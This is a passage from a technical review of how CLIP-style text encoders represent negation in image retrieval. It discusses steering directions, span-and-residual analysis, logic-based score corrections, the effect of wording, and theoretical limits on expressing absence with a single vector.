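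| Encoder (ViT-B/32) | Top-1, % (32B / 8B / 4B) | Top-5, % (32B / 8B / 4B) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.9 / 46.0 / 46.9 | 84.7 / 84.6 / 85.4 |
| CLIP with steering | 54.3 / 53.7 / 54.0 | 98.0 / 94.0 / 94.1 |
| CLIP-CC12M, retrained on 12 million examples | 53.1 / 55.9 / 55.0 | 88.0 / 89.3 / 88.3 |

With the largest judge, steering raised top-1 from 44.9% to 54.3%, a gain of about 85 of the 900 queries. It needed only the 4,000 captions and their negations, and no retraining of CLIP. On top-1, steering is roughly level with CLIP-CC12M, one of the retrained encoders. CLIP-CC12M scores higher with two of the three judges, but each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The study nonetheless describes steering as better than every retrained encoder it tested.

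The rise in top-5 from 84.7% to 98.0% overstates how much steering improved the results. On average, 44.9% of plain CLIP's first five results were correct, and steering raised this to 53.3%. If every result had an independent 53.3% chance of being correct, 97.8% of queries would have at least one correct result in five, almost the same as the steered score. The same calculation for plain CLIP gives 94.9%, well above its actual 84.7%, because its correct results are concentrated in the easier queries. Steering therefore raised the share of correct results by about eight points and also spread them more evenly over the queries.

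The direction clearly affects retrieval, but it is less clear that it improves the understanding of negation. For SimpleNeg, Sammani and colleagues report only the combined result of the two questions, so part of the gain could come from better matching of the wanted content. Their results on NegBench, an earlier benchmark with longer queries, make this a real possibility. With the 8B judge, plain CLIP's first result did not match the wanted content for 53.3% of queries. It matched that content but showed the excluded object for only another 7.3%.

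It is also puzzling that a single direction helps with so many different exclusions. Adding a fixed vector to the finished embedding would change each photograph's score by the same amount for "no fridge" as for "no cashier", apart from a rescaling. Steering inside the encoder can affect each query differently, because later layers can combine the added vector with the rest of the EOT's vector. A stronger negation signal at layer 5 might change what the EOT then takes in from "fridge". But steering might also just weaken the influence of the query's last words, which in "a kitchen with no fridge" happen to name the excluded object.

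Several controls could distinguish these explanations, but the study reports none of them. Steering equally strongly in a random direction would show whether any change of this size helps. Searching for "a kitchen" alone would show how much CLIP's results improve if it ignores the exclusion. The most direct test would be to steer the affirmative query "a kitchen with a fridge" with *W*. If *W* represents negation, the results should shift towards kitchens without fridges.

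The study also tuned α for the best top-1 accuracy and does not mention using a separate set of queries to do so, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new queries. A second benchmark uses generated pictures of unusual scenes, such as "a book not made of paper". Steering raised the number of queries with a correct first result from six to eight, but this is weak evidence because the benchmark has only ten queries.

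These tests all concern retrieval, which depends only on the pooled embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, steering would change the EOT's vector and the padding vectors after it, but the generator would still receive the original vectors for "no" and "fridge". In FLUX.1, steering would leave all the token embeddings unchanged because they come from T5. Sammani and colleagues did not generate images with a steered encoder, so it is unknown whether steering would remove the fridge from the picture.

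## Why the negation signal barely changes which images match

The negation signal changes CLIP's search results very little unless steering strengthens it. Alshehri and colleagues measured the effect with CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO photographs, then split each prompt's embedding into two parts to find out which part determines the ranking.

### Rankings for "a dog" and "no dog"

For each object category X, they ranked the photographs by similarity with "a X" and then with "no X". CLIP does well on "a X", with an AUC of 0.88.

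Adding "no" to a query should reverse the ranking of images, but the rankings for "X" and "no X" have a Spearman correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Trivially rewording a query gave a correlation of 0.95, and an unrelated query gave 0.27. Adding "no" therefore changes the ranking about as much as rewording the query without changing its meaning.

A second test counts how often a photograph without X outscores one with X when the query is "no X". Perfect negation would give 100% and random ranking 50%. If "no" had no effect at all, the result would be about 12% (100% minus 88%). CLIP scores 11.2%, so a random order would work much better than CLIP's for finding photographs without dogs. Retrained versions of CLIP also score well below 50%.

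### Splitting the embedding into span and residual

Let $t$ be the embedding of "no dog", $t_X$ the embedding of "a dog" and $v$ the embedding of a photograph, all of length 1. The span component is the part of $t$ that lies along $t_X$, and the residual is the part left over:

$$t_{\text{span}}=(t\cdot t_X)\,t_X,\qquad t_\perp=t-t_{\text{span}}$$

The residual is perpendicular to the embedding of "a dog", because $t_\perp\cdot t_X=t\cdot t_X-(t\cdot t_X)(t_X\cdot t_X)=0$. For a prompt that names two concepts, the span component is the weighted sum of their embeddings that is closest to the prompt's embedding, and the residual is what remains.

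Since $t$ is the sum of the two parts, the photograph's score splits in the same way:

$$v\cdot t=\underbrace{(t\cdot t_X)(v\cdot t_X)}_{\text{span score}}+\underbrace{v\cdot t_\perp}_{\text{residual score}}$$

The span score is the photograph's score for "a dog" multiplied by a constant. The difference vectors in the previous section imply that this constant is about 0.95 for "not" prompts. Because the constant is positive, ranking photographs by the span score alone gives the same ranking as "a dog". Only the residual can move photographs without dogs up that ranking.

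An invented two-dimensional example shows how the residual can shift the scores in the right direction but too little to change which image matches better. Let "a dog" be (1, 0) and "no dog" be (0.95, 0.31). A photograph of a dog is (0.30, −0.02), and a photograph without a dog is (0.18, 0.02). Additional coordinates would not affect the scores if both text vectors were zero there.

| Photograph | Span score | Residual score | Total for "no dog" |
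|---|---|---|---|
| with a dog | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 | 0.31 × (−0.02) = −0.006 | 0.279 |
| without a dog | 0.95 × 0.18 = 0.171 | 0.31 × 0.02 = 0.006 | 0.177 |

The residual correctly adds more to the score of the photograph without a dog, but only by 0.0124. The span adds 0.114 more to the score of the photograph with a dog, so that photograph ranks higher. The order flips only if the residual is multiplied by more than 0.114 / 0.0124, or about 9.2.

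There is separate evidence that the span makes up most of a CLIP text embedding. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) compared the embeddings of prompts such as "a photo of a bird, swamp" with the sum of the embeddings for "bird" and "swamp". Over 5,000 word pairs, the average cosine similarity was between 0.87 and 0.91 for three CLIP models. It was 0.79 for BERT, a language model that adjusts each word's vector to its context, and 0.99 for Word2Vec, an older system with one fixed vector per word.

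They take this as a sign that CLIP treats a phrase almost as a bag of words, but the numbers support only a narrower claim. In CLIP, the two single-word embeddings already have an average cosine of 0.61 to 0.70. Each therefore has a cosine of about 0.90 to 0.92 with their sum, so a prompt embedding that ignored "swamp" would score just as high. The measurement does show that most of the prompt embedding's squared length lies in the span of the two word embeddings, which is what matters here. A cosine of 0.87 with the sum puts at least 0.87² ≈ 76% of it there. None of these prompts contained a negation.

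### Gain and alignment

Length is a poor guide to influence, however. A component that adds the same amount to every photograph's score leaves the ranking unchanged, however long it is. Alshehri and colleagues therefore define operator gain by how much each part of the score varies from image to image:

$$G=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z_\perp)}{\mathrm{Var}(z_{\text{span}})+\mathrm{Var}(z_\perp)}$$

Here $z_{\text{span}}$ and $z_\perp$ are the span score and the residual score. In the invented example, the residual has about 10% of the squared length of "no dog", but the gain over the two photographs is only about 0.012.

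Operator alignment measures whether the residual points in the right direction, using the AUC from ranking photographs by the residual score alone. Alignment is 100% in the example because the residual correctly orders the only pair of photographs.

Gain limits how often the residual can change the order of two photographs. If score differences follow a normal distribution and the two parts of the score are independent, the share of pairs that change order is

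$$P(\text{inversion})=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{1-G}$$

A gain of 0.01 gives 3% of pairs, 0.1 gives 10%, and 0.5 gives 25%. These figures are approximate because the two parts are not fully independent. Their correlation averaged about 0.31 in absolute value over 500 concept pairs.

Under the same assumptions, the Spearman correlation of 0.94 between "a X" and "no X" corresponds to a gain of about 0.1, with roughly one in ten pairs of photographs changing order. But the AUC for "no X" is about what it would be if "no" had no effect. So "no" reorders some photographs, but on balance it does not move those without X higher in the ranking.

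For single negation, Alshehri and colleagues report an average alignment of 68%, so the residual leans the right way. To test whether weakness is what holds it back, they multiplied it by a factor λ:

$$t_\lambda=t_{\text{span}}+\lambda\,t_\perp$$

At λ = 1 this is the ordinary embedding, and as λ grows the ranking approaches the one the residual would give alone. In the invented example, λ = 10 correctly ranks the photograph without a dog (0.233) above the one with a dog (0.223). On the COCO photographs, amplification raised the AUC for negation from 12% to about 66%. Amplification adds no new information, so the embedding already contained usable information about negation that had little effect on the ordinary score.

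Alshehri and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is how similarity combines the evidence, rather than what the encoder represents. The amplification test supports only part of that conclusion. Even with the span removed, the residual orders about two pairs in three correctly, while CLIP's score for "a X" separates the same photographs 88% of the time. The negation signal is too weak to change most rankings, and it is also much less accurate than CLIP's detection of the object.

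Alignment also depends on how the negation is phrased. In a comparison of phrasings, "no X" had an alignment of only 53%, close to chance. The test in which CLIP scored 11.2% used "no X", so low alignment probably contributed to that result, along with low gain. Amplifying a residual that is right 53% of the time would raise the AUC only to about chance.

### Information that the similarity score does not use

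CLIP has a similar problem with matching colors to objects. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, used simple scenes such as a blue cylinder beside a red cube. They trained linear probes to read a named object's attribute from CLIP's embeddings and tested them on combinations absent from the training data. The probes' accuracy was at least 99% on text and 95% on images. Yet when CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, it scored 58%, 53% and 50% on three synthetic datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

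They then kept both encoders fixed and trained a single matrix $A$, multiplying every text embedding by it before taking the dot product with the image embedding. Accuracy on the same three datasets rose to 95%, 97% and 94%. Both encoders had represented which attribute belonged to which object, but in directions that were not aligned with each other.

One of their controls gives another reason to be cautious about the negation probe's 99% accuracy. They trained encoders to register which attributes were present but not which object had them, and a probe on the text embeddings still reached 85% accuracy.

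Koishigarina and colleagues did not test negation, so a matrix like $A$ might not make CLIP match "no dog" correctly. Their result still matters for image generators, because the generator in Stable Diffusion 1.x applies its own learned matrices to the token embeddings, and these could in principle respond strongly to a component as small as the residual. The low gain explains why "no" barely affects CLIP's matching, but it does not prove that "no" must have little effect on a generator.

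### Applying "not" outside the encoder

CLIP detects dogs well and processes "no dog" badly, so one remedy is to ask it only about the dog. Alshehri and colleagues call this factored scoring. A language model first parses the query into concepts, marks which ones the query excludes and identifies how they combine. CLIP then scores the photograph against each concept separately, and a formula turns each similarity $s$ into a presence score between 0 and 1:

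$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(s-\mu)}}$$

The threshold μ is the similarity at which $p$ equals 0.5, and β sets how sharply $p$ changes around it. For CLIP, μ is 0.22 and β is 30. The score for an excluded concept is $1 - p$ instead of $p$. In the invented example, the photograph with a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with "a dog", and the one without has 0.18, which give presence scores of 0.92 and 0.23. Their scores for "no dog" are then 0.08 and 0.77, so the photograph without a dog ranks first.

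This method reaches an AUC of 88.7% on "no X", compared with CLIP's 11.2%. Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* exactly reverses the ranking, so the 88.7% measures how well CLIP detects X rather than any understanding of negation.

Factored scoring discards everything in the query except the listed concepts, including the setting and style. The full method, Logic-Constrained Score Editing (LCSE), keeps CLIP's ordinary score and adds a correction:

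$$s_{\text{LCSE}}=s_{\text{hol}}+\frac1\beta\left[\mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{logic}})-\mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{soft}})\right],\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $s_{\text{hol}}$ is the ordinary similarity with the whole query, and $p_{\text{soft}}$ is the plain average of the presence scores, ignoring any negation. $p_{\text{logic}}$ applies the negations and combines the results according to the query's logic. For "and", it uses the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. The plain average of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.18. If the query contains no logical operator, $p_{\text{logic}}$ and $p_{\text{soft}}$ cancel and the score does not change.

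For a single negation, $p_{\text{logic}}$ is 1 − *p* and $p_{\text{soft}}$ is *p*, and the formula reduces to

$$s_{\text{LCSE}}=s_{\text{hol}}-2(s_X-\mu)$$

where $s_X$ is the similarity with the concept alone. The photograph with a dog drops from 0.279 to 0.119, and the one without a dog rises from 0.177 to 0.257. In terms of the decomposition, the correction subtracts twice the embedding of "a dog", which turns "no dog" from (0.95, 0.31) into (−1.05, 0.31). LCSE therefore reverses the span component and leaves the residual at its original size. It needs hardly any help from the encoder's own representation of "no".

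### How well the remedy works

Alshehri and colleagues built FACTOR-Bench, a benchmark in which each item has one photograph and two captions, such as "bicycle" and "no bicycle". On the 300 negation items, CLIP chose the correct caption 58.0% of the time and LCSE 88.0%. Using LCSE with SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same general design, raised the score from 59.7% to 92.7%.

CLIP's 58.0% is much higher than its 11.2% on rankings because choosing between two captions for one photograph is a different task. Both captions share most of the span score, so that part cancels out. In the invented example, the photograph with a dog scores 0.300 for "a dog" and 0.279 for "no dog", so CLIP picks the right caption. The photograph without a dog scores 0.180 and 0.177, so CLIP wrongly picks "a dog" again. Always choosing the affirmative caption gives about 50% on FACTOR-Bench, because the negated caption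 is correct in about half the items. The two-caption format also helps explain CLIP's 66.9% on VALSE.

The threshold matters in such comparisons because it determines whether the correction favors or penalizes the negated caption. Lowering the threshold μ from 0.22 to 0.18 reduces LCSE's accuracy on negation from 88.0% to 58.3%. About 50 labelled images are enough to find the right value for CLIP. When photographs are ranked for one single-negation query, the threshold adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change the ranking.

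Keeping the original score helps on longer captions. On the NegBench retrieval test, CLIP placed the right image among its first five results for 48.0% of queries, and LCSE raised this to 50.8%. Using the factored score alone lowered it to 34.5%, although that version did better than LCSE on FACTOR-Bench's minimal captions. On ordinary COCO captions, LCSE and CLIP have nearly equal retrieval scores (55.2% and 55.3%), mostly because LCSE is designed to correct only captions with an explicit operator, and 97.5% of these captions have none.

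Two later methods also score the excluded concept separately. Pokhrel and colleagues take the evidence *e* that an object is present and reflect it around a reference value *c*, giving 2*c* − *e*. LCSE does nearly the same for a single negation. Its score, $s_{\text{hol}}-2(s_X-\mu)$, is close to $2\mu-s_X$ because CLIP scores "no X" almost like "a X". Reflection raised CLIP's accuracy from 6.8% to 68.1% on the four-caption questions with a negation-only answer, and from 3.3% to 71.3% on a second collection, VOC2007.

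On COCO, however, adding reflection lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 76.8% when the correct caption was affirmative, and from 75.7% to 65.8% when it mixed affirmed and excluded content. A single threshold does not put negated and affirmative captions on quite the same scale. Setting the reference from the objects named in the competing captions raised the negation-only results to 84.5% and 94.2%, but a search query has no competing captions.

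Kim and colleagues tested a harder form of retrieval, in which every wrong photograph contains both the wanted object and the excluded one, so a method cannot succeed by finding the wanted object and ignoring the rest of the query. They report mean average precision, which is higher when correct photographs rank nearer the top. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 63.2%, and eight other unmodified encoders scored between 61% and 63%, so using a larger model did not help. Removing the excluded concept's direction from the text embedding gave 73.2%, and additionally penalizing photographs in which CLIP detects that concept gave 82.8%.

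### Where separate scoring fails

All of these methods depend on detecting the excluded object. When Alshehri and colleagues grouped the FACTOR-Bench items by how well CLIP detects the hardest concept in each, LCSE scored 90.4% in the best group and 76.0% in the worst. An object that is present can get a low presence score because it is small, partly hidden or unfamiliar to CLIP. Images can also score highly for objects they don't contain, and Kim and colleagues' adjustments reduce these false alarms without eliminating them.

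LCSE's formula also depends on a correct parse of the query. The parser must treat "X-free" as an exclusion but not "no smoking sign", which describes an object that should be present. FACTOR-Bench supplies correct parses by default, and using GPT-4.1-mini's parses instead lowered performance by only 0.3 points. But the benchmark's captions follow simple templates, so this result is weak evidence of how well parsing would work on loosely worded requests. The main tests cover one or two concepts, and a smaller test of 145 items covers three or four.

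Some negations need more than a correct parse and a reliable detector. Pokhrel and colleagues point out that, for "a fruit not in a bowl", detecting a bowl does not show whether the fruit is inside it. Negated attributes and actions, such as the skier not looking at the camera, raise the same difficulty.

A more basic obstacle for image generation is that these methods score pictures that already exist. They could help choose among several finished pictures of "a man without glasses", but they do not change the vectors the generator uses to draw them.

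## How the wording of an exclusion changes its encoding

A user who wants a picture without a dog can write "no dog", "not a dog", "without a dog" or "a cat instead of a dog". The text encoder gives each phrase a different vector, and some vectors represent the exclusion more accurately than others. When a prompt excludes two concepts, the vector can even signal inclusion instead of exclusion.

### "Not a", "without a", "lacking a" and "no"

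Alshehri and colleagues compared four ways of negating a single object. For each, they measured the residual's alignment, where 0.50 is chance.

| Wording | Alignment |
|---|---|
| "not a X" | 0.65 |
| "without a X" | 0.59 |
| "lacking a X" | 0.55 |
| "no X" | 0.53 |

Even with unlimited amplification, "without a dog" would therefore reach an AUC of only about 0.59.

"No" may score low partly because each phrase is compared with "a X". Three of the phrases contain "a X" unchanged, but "no X" drops the article, so its residual reflects both the negation and the missing article. The gap between 0.55 and 0.53 probably means little, because the alignment of the negation residual varies a lot between concepts (standard deviation 0.15 across 77 concepts). Alshehri and colleagues also don't report a gain for each wording, so the best-aligned phrase may not be the one that affects the score most.

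In *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found a different order on CC-Neg, their benchmark of true captions paired with false negated ones. They report that CLIP does best when the false caption uses "no". Pooling their detailed results gives 67.7% for "no", 66.0% for "without" and 65.5% for "not". However, only 437 of the roughly 40,000 test captions use "no", so the score for "no" has a standard error of about 2.2 points and its lead could be due to chance.

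The two tests also measure different things. In CC-Neg, the negated object is always visible, so an encoder could pass by giving every negated caption a lower score. To pass the alignment test, the residual must match photographs without the object better than photographs with it.

The amount of detail in a CC-Neg caption affects accuracy more than the choice of negation word, at least for "not". When the word is "not", accuracy falls from 68.1% for captions with one detail about the subject to 59.1% for captions with three, but it hardly changes when the word is "without" (66.1% and 65.4%). A language model chose the negation word to suit each caption, so the difference between "not" and "without" may come from the captions rather than the words.

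A prompt can also deny a whole statement instead of excluding one object from a scene. *TNG-CLIP* (2025), a method for generating training captions, treats the two as separate types of negation and uses 18 patterns for denying a whole caption. Singh and colleagues tested one such pattern by having CLIP classify pictures using one negated prompt per class, such as "this is not a photo of a dog". A model that understood "not" would avoid the correct class. CLIP still chose it almost as often as with affirmative prompts, with a drop of only 0.98 points on average over eight image collections. Every prompt contains the same negation, so any effect it has equally on all classes cancels out. The result therefore shows that the negation's effect on individual classes is too weak to change CLIP's choice.

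### Two concepts and four groups of images

For queries that name two objects, A and B, Alshehri and colleagues divided the COCO photographs into four groups: those with both objects, only A, only B, and neither. They then checked which group had the highest average similarity to each query.

| Query | Group that fits | Group CLIP prefers |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" | both | both for 60% of object pairs, only A or only B for the rest |
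| "not A" | only B or neither | a group containing A for 91% of pairs |
| "neither A nor B" | neither | both; neither for 0% of pairs |

When a query names two objects, CLIP's score for a photograph behaves roughly like an average of the photograph's similarities with each object. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with an object it shows and 0.18 with one it doesn't. The average is then 0.30 for photographs with both objects, 0.24 for those with one and 0.18 for those with neither. If the score were only this average, photographs with both objects would rank first however the query was worded. Real scores vary more than this, which is why even "A and B" does not always rank photographs with both objects first.

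For "A and B", the scores correlate at 0.82 with the average of the two similarities and at 0.74 with the lower one. The lower similarity would be a better guide, because a photograph satisfies "and" only if it shows both objects.

### Why amplification cannot repair "neither"

Amplification helps with single negation because the residual tends to point towards photographs without the object. The residual of "neither A nor B" has an alignment of 17%, far below chance, so amplifying it moves the encoding further in the wrong direction.

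Over 200 object pairs, the residual for "neither" was worse than about 99.5% of random directions, so it is not random noise. "Neither" thus produces a more distinctive signal than single negation does, but in the wrong direction.

The word "neither" does not explain the alignment of 0.19 for "neither A nor B", because "not A and not B", which means the same thing, has an alignment of 0.18 in the same test. The two residuals have a cosine similarity of 0.81.

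Alshehri and colleagues conclude that the residual encodes whether the named objects are prominent in the picture, not whether they should be absent. Its average score is 0.063 for photographs with both objects, 0.060 for only A, 0.047 for only B and 0.004 for neither. The researchers do not explain why a second negation reverses the signal. Naming two objects may add a general "several objects" component, which matches crowded photographs better than empty ones. Comparing the residuals of "neither A nor B" and "A and B" would help test this.

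Reversing the sign of the residual would turn an alignment of 17% into 83%. But the system would first have to detect that the query contains "neither", since the residual of "A and B" already points in the right direction. The reversal would use CLIP to detect the objects but apply the logic outside the encoder.

### Changing a connecting word or a concept

Swapping "and" for "or" hardly reorders the photographs. Alshehri and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.93 or 0.94 between the orders before and after the swap, close to the 0.95 for a trivial rewording. Swapping a concept reorders the photographs far more. They report a correlation of 0.64 for concept swaps in general, but also give a figure of 0.47, which they illustrate with "cat and dog" changed to "bird and dog". They do not explain the difference between the two figures.

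The comparison somewhat exaggerates how poorly CLIP distinguishes "and" from "or". Even a perfect system would produce similar rankings for the two queries, because they differ only on photographs with exactly one of the objects. In a more direct test, CLIP had to choose between "A or B" and "A and B" for a photograph with only one of the objects. It chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

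*Logic Unseen* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the exclusion word "except". CLIP ViT-L/14 gave a photograph and the caption "All the kids are happily running, including the boy on the left" a score of 21.84. Changing "including" to "except" made the caption false but raised the score to 22.69. Changing "happily" to "sadly" lowered it by 3.62.

This suggests that an antonym, which has a visual meaning, can affect the embedding more than a word that only changes the logic. If so, "clean-shaven" might exclude a beard better than "without a beard". But the evidence is a single caption, and the study did not compare exclusions with affirmative paraphrases like "clean-shaven".

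### "A but not B" and "A instead of B"

A contrastive prompt names one thing to include and another to exclude. Alshehri and colleagues found that for "a A but not a B", the span component gives A 59% of the weight and B 41%, compared with 52% and 48% for "A and B". "But not" reduces the weight of B slightly, but containing B still raises a photograph's span score. With the similarities from the earlier example, the span scores are proportional to 0.30 for a photograph with both objects and 0.25 for one with only A.

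When choosing between two captions, CLIP was correct on 66.0% of "A but not B" items and 54.4% of "neither" items. With 250 items of each type, 54.4% is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. Alshehri and colleagues do not report the residual's alignment for "A but not B", so we don't know whether amplification would help.

Tests with four captions show a larger gap. *HANCLIP* (Le, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP ViT-B/32 chose correctly 39.5% of the time when the right answer had the form "This image includes A but not B", and 6.9% of the time when it had the form "This image does not include B". For ViT-L/14, the figures were 41.6% and 7.7%.

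This does not mean that the encoder understands "but not" better than "not", because merely matching object names would also favor the "but not" form. A correct "A but not B" caption names a visible object as well as an absent one, while a correct "not B" caption names only an absent one. The questions come from NegBench. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced that benchmark and found that models often choose a caption that wrongly denies an object in the picture. Models favor such a caption because it mentions a visible object, despite the "not".

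None of these studies gives a separate score for "A instead of B" or "A rather than B". Zhou, Tang and colleagues report that existing models average 41.5% on negation and 47.0% on contrast, but the typical keywords they list for contrast, such as "although" and "whereas", include neither phrase. If CLIP treats these phrases like "but not", naming B would still pull the embedding towards B.

Word order also matters for generators that use CLIP's token embeddings. Because of the causal mask, the vector for "cat" in "a cat instead of a dog" is the same as in "a cat". In "not a dog but a cat", the vector for "cat" can depend on both "not" and "dog".

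### Double negation and HANCLIP's templates

An encoder that ignored negation would still match a double negation such as "the chair is not missing" with pictures of chairs, so success on double negations is weak evidence that an encoder represents negation.

HANCLIP uses such sentences as training data. Le and colleagues took 20,000 examples from CC-Neg, each with an image, a true caption *P* and a false negated caption *N*. They put each true caption into one of 26 templates to create a third text, *P′*. The templates include "It is not true that not ...", "... is not absent", "Not something else, but ..." and "It is not something else; rather, ...". Each template contains or implies a negation but still affirms the caption.

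One part of the training objective pulls *P′* towards the image and the true caption and pushes the false caption away. It measures distance in a hyperbolic space, where distances grow rapidly towards the edge. A second part works on angles. With *p*, *p′* and *n* as the embeddings of the three texts, it minimises the average of

$$1-\cos(p-n,\;p'-n)+\cos(n-p',\;p-p')$$

The first cosine raises the encoder's score when *P* and *P′* lie in the same direction from *N*. The second lowers the score when *P* and *N* lie in the same direction from *P′*.

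The training raised CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy from 6.9% to 10.9% on "does not include B" and from 39.5% to 43.4% on "A but not B". Accuracy on affirmative captions fell from 69.2% to 62.4%. Accuracy on "does not include B" remained well below the 25% expected from guessing.

In Le and colleagues' results, "A but not B" gained more than pure negation in LongCLIP and SmartCLIP, two variants built for longer captions, but not in any of the three standard CLIP models. Pure negation gained slightly more in ViT-B/32 (3.96 points against 3.93) and clearly more in ViT-B/16 (3.86 against 1.00). These results contradict the paper's statement that "A but not B" gained more in every model, which Le and colleagues suggest is because the included object gives the encoder something to compare with.

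The results do not include separate scores for the 26 templates, so they do not show how CLIP encodes "not something else, but" or any of the double negations. The templates with "something else" are also a poor stand-in for "not a dog, but a cat", because "something else" names no particular object. The encoder might have learned to recognise the templates as wording that does not change the meaning of a true caption.

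### Fixed and natural phrasing in chest X-ray prompts

Vu and Sheshappanavar compared fixed and natural phrasing in CheXagent, a CLIP-style model for chest X-rays. Their 99 prompts affirmed or denied pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They projected the text embeddings into two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together.

In the original model, the encodings of affirmations and denials overlapped, and natural denials often lay near natural affirmations. Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning on 230 images separated the structured affirmations from the structured denials, but the natural ones still overlapped, so a model can learn to recognise negation in one format without recognising it in freer wording. A second version, which also trained on opposite prompts and images, separated both kinds.

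Retrieval accuracy for prompts with negation also rose, by about 10% with the first method and nearly 15% with the second, but fell slightly for affirmative prompts. The test used only 70 images and one medical condition, so the results may not apply to everyday prompts.

The original model's embeddings may still have contained the information despite the overlap, because a two-dimensional projection can miss a small but consistent difference. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* likewise found no separation between CLIP's affirmative and negated captions in a projection onto the directions of greatest variation. Yet Sammani and colleagues' linear probe distinguished such captions almost perfectly using the encoder's internal vectors.

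## Whether a single vector can express absence

None of the common ways to phrase an exclusion produces a CLIP vector that reliably scores pictures without the object higher than pictures with it. Three papers argue that better wording or training could not fully solve this, because a single vector compared by cosine similarity cannot represent negation. But at least one vector does rank pictures by whether the object is absent, so each argument must either rule out that vector by assumption or require more than a correct ranking.

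### Ranking by the opposite vector

Let $t_X$ be the embedding of "a X" and $v$ the embedding of a photograph. The opposite vector, $-t_X$, also has length 1, and its score is

$$v\cdot(-t_X)=-(v\cdot t_X)$$

If a photograph with a dog scores 0.30 for "a dog" and one without scores 0.18, the opposite vector gives them −0.30 and −0.18, so the photograph without a dog ranks first. The opposite vector reverses the order of every pair of photographs in this way. Alshehri and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.88 for detecting presence, so the opposite vector has an AUC of 0.88 for detecting absence. CLIP's embedding of "no X" scores 11.2%. Factored scoring applies the same reversal to the score instead of the vector.

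A general result about search systems supports the same conclusion. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) considers a table with +1 wherever a document matches a query and −1 elsewhere. The table's sign rank is the lowest rank of any matrix whose entries have those signs. A system with one vector per query and per document needs either that many dimensions or one fewer. Adding a query "not X" for every query "X" adds a copy of each row with its signs flipped. Flipping the signs of the query vectors produces those rows, so the sign rank stays the same.

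### Similarity between negated captions

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, ask whether even perfect encoders could place all texts and images correctly. They imagine *M* mutually exclusive objects, no more than the space has dimensions, and give each object *x* one image vector $i(x)$ and one text vector $t(x)$. Writing ¬*x* for "not x", they require three things of any two objects *x* and *y*:

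- $t(x)\cdot t(\neg x)<t(y)\cdot t(\neg x)$, so "not chair" is less similar to "chair" than to "penguin".
- $i(x)\cdot t(\neg x)<i(x)\cdot t(y)$, so a picture of a chair matches "not chair" even less than it matches "penguin".
- $t(x)\cdot t(y)<t(\neg x)\cdot t(\neg y)$, so "not chair" and "not penguin" are more alike than "chair" and "penguin", because many pictures fit both negated captions.

The proof, in the supplement to *Is CLIP ideal?*, spreads the objects as evenly as possible. Every pair then has a cosine of −1/(*M* − 1), and all the image vectors add up to zero. To meet the first two requirements, Kang and colleagues choose the vector for "not x" that is as far as possible from *x*'s image and as close as possible to all the others. That vector maximises

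$$t(\neg x)\cdot\Big(\sum_{v\ne x}i(v)-i(x)\Big)=t(\neg x)\cdot\Big(\sum_{v}i(v)-2\,i(x)\Big)=-2\,t(\neg x)\cdot i(x)$$

The maximum is at $t(\neg x)=-i(x)$, the opposite of the object's image vector. With three objects, the vectors are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not chair" and "not penguin" also have a cosine of −0.5. This is too low to meet the third requirement.

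The opposite vector is therefore derived in the argument, then rejected because it is similar to the vectors of other negated captions. Requiring those vectors to be dissimilar is reasonable for comparing captions, but it has no effect on how pictures rank for a given caption.

Even the conflict with the third requirement disappears on closer inspection, because the maximisation demands more than the three inequalities do. Evenly spread objects fill only *M* − 1 dimensions, so the space has at least one direction *u* perpendicular to all of them. Let

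$$t(\neg x)=-0.6\,i(x)+0.8\,u$$

This vector has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. In the three-object example, "not chair" now has a cosine of −0.6 with "chair", 0.3 with "penguin" and 0.36 × (−0.5) + 0.64 = 0.46 with "not penguin". All three requirements hold. Since *u* is perpendicular to every image, pictures rank in the same order as they do for the opposite vector. The proof therefore does not show that CLIP-style spaces cannot represent negation. This counterexample does not address the paper's separate arguments about attributes and spatial relations.

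### Matching every picture without a cat

Kang and colleagues point out that a strict reading of "not X" would require a cosine near 1 with every picture that lacks X. No vector can meet this requirement, because two pictures that each have a cosine of at least 0.9 with the same vector must have a cosine of at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62 with each other. Two pictures that lack X, such as one of a penguin and one of a lamp, need not be that similar.

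Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, make a stronger claim, that no unit vector *n* separates cat pictures from all others with a positive margin. They suppose that one does, so that every cat picture scores at most β and every other picture at least β + δ, with δ above zero. They then take *m* pictures without cats, with embeddings $u_1,\dots,u_m$ whose cosines with each other are at most γ. Adding up their scores gives

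$$m(\beta+\delta)\le n\cdot\sum_{k}u_k\le\Big\lVert\sum_{k}u_k\Big\rVert\le\sqrt{m+\gamma\,m(m-1)}$$

If γ is close to zero, β + δ can be at most about 1/√*m*. This bound approaches zero as the number of unrelated pictures, *m*, grows, so β + δ cannot be positive. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues conclude that this contradicts a positive δ.

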